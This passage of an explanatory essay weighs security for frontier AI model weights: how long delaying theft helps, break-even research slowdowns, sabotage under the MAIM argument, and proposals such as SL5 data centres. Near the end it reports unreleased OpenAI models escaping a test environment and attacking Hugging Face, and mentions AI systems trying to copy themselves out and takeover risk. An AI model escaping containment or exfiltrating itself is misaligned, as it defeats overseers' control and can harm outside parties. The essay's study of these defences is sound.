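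The leader might also need the time to prepare a defence. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model with the abilities of Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which would give the United States about four months to strengthen its computer systems. If defenders always need four months after a leader finishes such a model, a three-month delay would let them finish with a month to spare if thieves would otherwise get the model after two months, but would leave them a month short if thieves would otherwise get it immediately.

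A real defence wouldn't fail completely if it were a month late, because fixing each flaw helps a little. Other defences take so long that three months would hardly matter. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

Delaying a theft might also be worthwhile if the delay lasts until the leader can better secure its next models. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company that waited to activate SL5 until it had a research-capable model would need to hold off thieves for those six months, and a three-month delay would cover only half that time.

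### How much slowdown cancels the benefit

Security measures can slow the leader's research. If they slow it enough, the leader ends up no further ahead of the thief than it would have been without them. The next table gives the smallest slowdown that has this effect by month 18, if the measures are in force from month 12.

| | Lead measured in months | Lead measured in capability |
|---|---|---|
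| Steady progress, equal follower | 50% | 50% |
| Accelerating progress, equal follower | 50% | 50% |
| Accelerating progress, follower with half the research rate | 25% | 14% |

A leader working at half speed makes three months of progress in six months. An equally capable thief working at full speed makes the same progress in the three months after it gets the copy, so the two end up level. Acceleration doesn't change this, because it makes lost months more valuable for both the leader and the thief.

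A slower thief would have made less use of the extra three months, so a smaller slowdown cancels the benefit. By the same arithmetic, a 5 percent slowdown would cancel the benefit in months against a thief with a tenth of the leader's research rate. Accepting a large slowdown for a short delay therefore makes little sense against a follower with very few chips. But if the leader could keep the month-12 model from the follower with half its research rate until after month 18, it would be further ahead than after an immediate theft, even if it stopped its research for all six months.

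The break-even slowdown is lower if theft is uncertain or the security measures must stay in force longer. The table's break-even slowdown of 50 percent falls to 25 percent if there is only a 50 percent chance that anyone would steal the model, or if theft is certain but the measures last a year.

A 25 percent slowdown for six months also sets the leader back a month and a half relative to every competitor that doesn't steal. In month 18, its software would be about 16 percent worse than without the slowdown if progress is steady, and less than half as good if progress accelerates.

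### Why security slows research

Brundage thinks security sets AI companies back more through lost time than through spending on staff and equipment. If fewer employees can use the weights, those without access find it harder to contribute. If each team sees only the information it needs, fewer people can spot the solution to a problem. Employees dislike even ordinary precautions such as having to use a company phone. Requiring a government security clearance would exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on.

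Companies have little time to lose when their closest competitors are only a few months behind. Brundage says a security measure would be untenable if it slowed research by 50 percent or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. The 50 percent is hypothetical, and he adds that most measures are much less disruptive. He expects companies to keep tightening security gradually, but not by enough to stop the most capable states.

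Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow a company down. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers would use a network with no connection to the outside world, and the systems that hold the weights would run only code that the company had tested and signed. Any transfer too large for the limit on outgoing data would have to travel on encrypted disks. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, although Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a company might carry updates between sites once a day. AI agents could run their experiments in a less restricted part of the network, which should preserve some of the speed of automated research.

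### Brundage's reply to the pessimists

Brundage agrees that protecting everything against the best attackers would cost too much. He proposes protecting only the most important weights, and only when it matters. The aim is to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. This standard makes sense if followers can catch up by themselves, because the protection then doesn't have to last forever.

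Brundage also gives examples of security that works. Governments have mostly kept nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands while keeping them ready for use. Companies that certify the identity of websites routinely protect secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, even though billions of people rely on those keys. A research model is harder to protect than a key, since its developer keeps changing it and has to run it on thousands of chips. But Brundage's point is that people can use either one through a controlled system without holding the file.

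Companies could also share the cost. Governments could pay for better security features in chips, and for free software that lets employees use and train a model without being able to copy it. Brundage expects such tools to become cheaper with practice, but says we won't know by how much until someone tries.

He would protect weights before research secrets because secrets leak much more easily. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* likewise calls weights "uniquely defensible". Brundage adds that research secrets are valuable only because people with computing hardware can use them to make better weights or use weights more effectively.

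Protecting secrets would also disrupt work more. The highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe includes a ban on remote work on the most sensitive methods, travel restrictions and possibly on-site housing. The experts they consulted generally agreed that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed on whether the benefit justified the cost.

Aschenbrenner reverses Brundage's priorities. In *Situational Awareness* he predicted that coming breakthroughs in methods would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times as large. Who is right depends partly on whether the follower has enough chips to train an equivalent model with stolen methods. If it doesn't, Brundage's order makes more sense.

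### The risk that rivals respond with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang doubt that other states would let a country keep a decisive lead. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They also think that trying to secure AI projects against a superpower is implausible, self-destructive and likely to escalate the conflict.

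In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeated the argument in response to critics. They argued that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage an AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

The first table shows why a rival might worry. If progress is accelerating and the rival steals nothing, the leader is 11 or 38 times ahead by month 18. Theft is a comparatively peaceful way to avoid this, and a state that can no longer steal the model may consider attacking the data centre instead.

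*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related problem. Under MAIM, a state could respond to a threatening project with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks. If AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

Securing weights might also encourage countries to race, because coming first is worth more if the loser can't steal the winning model. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* presents this only as a plausible side effect.

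This is a serious objection to making a project invulnerable, but a weaker one to delaying theft. A limit on how much data can leave a building doesn't stop anyone from cutting off its electricity. Thiergart and colleagues say that the choice of building standards depends on whether a company wants to prevent only theft or also sabotage. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals could in principle choose the standards that prevent only theft.

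Defences against theft would be difficult to separate from defences against sabotage. Vetting employees and isolating networks protect against both spies and saboteurs, and a rival cannot easily tell what a secret facility can withstand. Some defenders also want to stop sabotage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists it among the threats that a national security programme for AI should address.

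### Checks on power at home

Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that this prospect could provoke rivals to strike first. They also worry that people with secret access to the best models could threaten institutions in their own country, perhaps by using the models to persuade key decision-makers.

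They mention that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. But theft is a poor way to preserve those checks, because it gives the model to a foreign intelligence service and leaves courts, legislatures and the public with no more access than before.

Governments can see what a leading company is doing without making its weights easier to steal. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how far they have automated their research, and that independent auditors examine their systems or even work inside the companies. This would give spies more people to recruit, but the auditors could inspect a model without being able to copy its weights.

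### Using the lead for safety

The usual reply to these objections is that a leader with time to spare can be more careful. IFP argues that a larger American lead would let companies move computing power from automated research to safety and security work. It would also give the United States more time to prepare for new risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

The length of the lead determines how much safety work is possible. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes scenarios with different levels of political support for safety. With strong international cooperation, there might be ten years for safety work. If the US government secured a lead, there might be one to three years. A company acting mostly by itself would have a lead of two to nine months. Delaying theft by three months could make a real difference to that company, but could not move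 it into one of the better scenarios.

In the example of the equal follower, a three-month delay lets the leader pause in month 18 for up to three months before the thief reaches its level. Against the slower follower, the delay means the leader could pause for nine months instead of six. These pauses are only possible if no other competitor is close behind, and security against a Chinese thief doesn't slow an American rival that is two months behind.

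A leader might also use its lead only to get further ahead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a company one to 12 months ahead will tend to keep going and accept a large risk of an AI takeover to improve its chances of winning. The plan is meant to make good use of the limited resources such a company would spend on safety, but it doesn't ensure a high degree of safety. The safety argument for delaying theft is therefore much stronger if something obliges the leader to use the time well. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

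Security can also make AI safer directly. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. IFP thinks testing such models in a highly secure facility would make escapes less likely. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to overlap substantially with defences against AI systems that try to copy themselves out. A company might therefore accept some slowdown from security even if it expected its rivals to catch up soon.

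### Proposals for protecting weights

IFP recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency write guidelines for protecting weights, with SL4 and SL5 as the targets. It also wants the government to build a secure computing cluster where companies could move especially sensitive models. IFP cites a RAND estimate that the cluster would cost $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. Even the larger version would cost less than 0.2 percent of what Alphabet plans to spend on infrastructure this year.

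These prices are for facilities that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that developers could build such facilities now with proven technology, but that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for many purposes. They would suit a government agency that wants to use a model safely, but would be much less useful to a company whose model helps train its successor, because that company needs to change its software constantly.

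Nevo proposes starting with small pilot facilities of this kind and then building full-scale SL5 data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Government hackers and spies would test important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. He recommends developing the tools before deciding whether to use them, since having the option doesn't in itself slow AI development. This makes sense if delaying a theft is most valuable near a threshold, because a company with the tools ready could accept the slowdown only when it had a model that justified it.

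Nevo doubts that companies will do enough by themselves, because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that invested heavily in security could fall behind competitors that didn't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic similarly argues that it could fall behind if it adopted some measures alone, so it now presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not weaken its existing protections.

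Common rules would reduce this problem among American companies, but not their disadvantage against foreign competitors. RAND has outlined several ways to enforce such rules. The government could impose standards on high-risk developers or require approval before federal agencies use a company's AI. An industry group could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with more government help. So far, the US approach is mostly voluntary. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is optional for private companies. The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft is meant as a basis for more specific guidelines.

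Secure buildings and chips take years to develop, so work on them has to start before anyone knows for certain that they will be needed. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. SL5 may not be available until 2029, so the first fully automated researchers could exist before their developers can protect them at that level.
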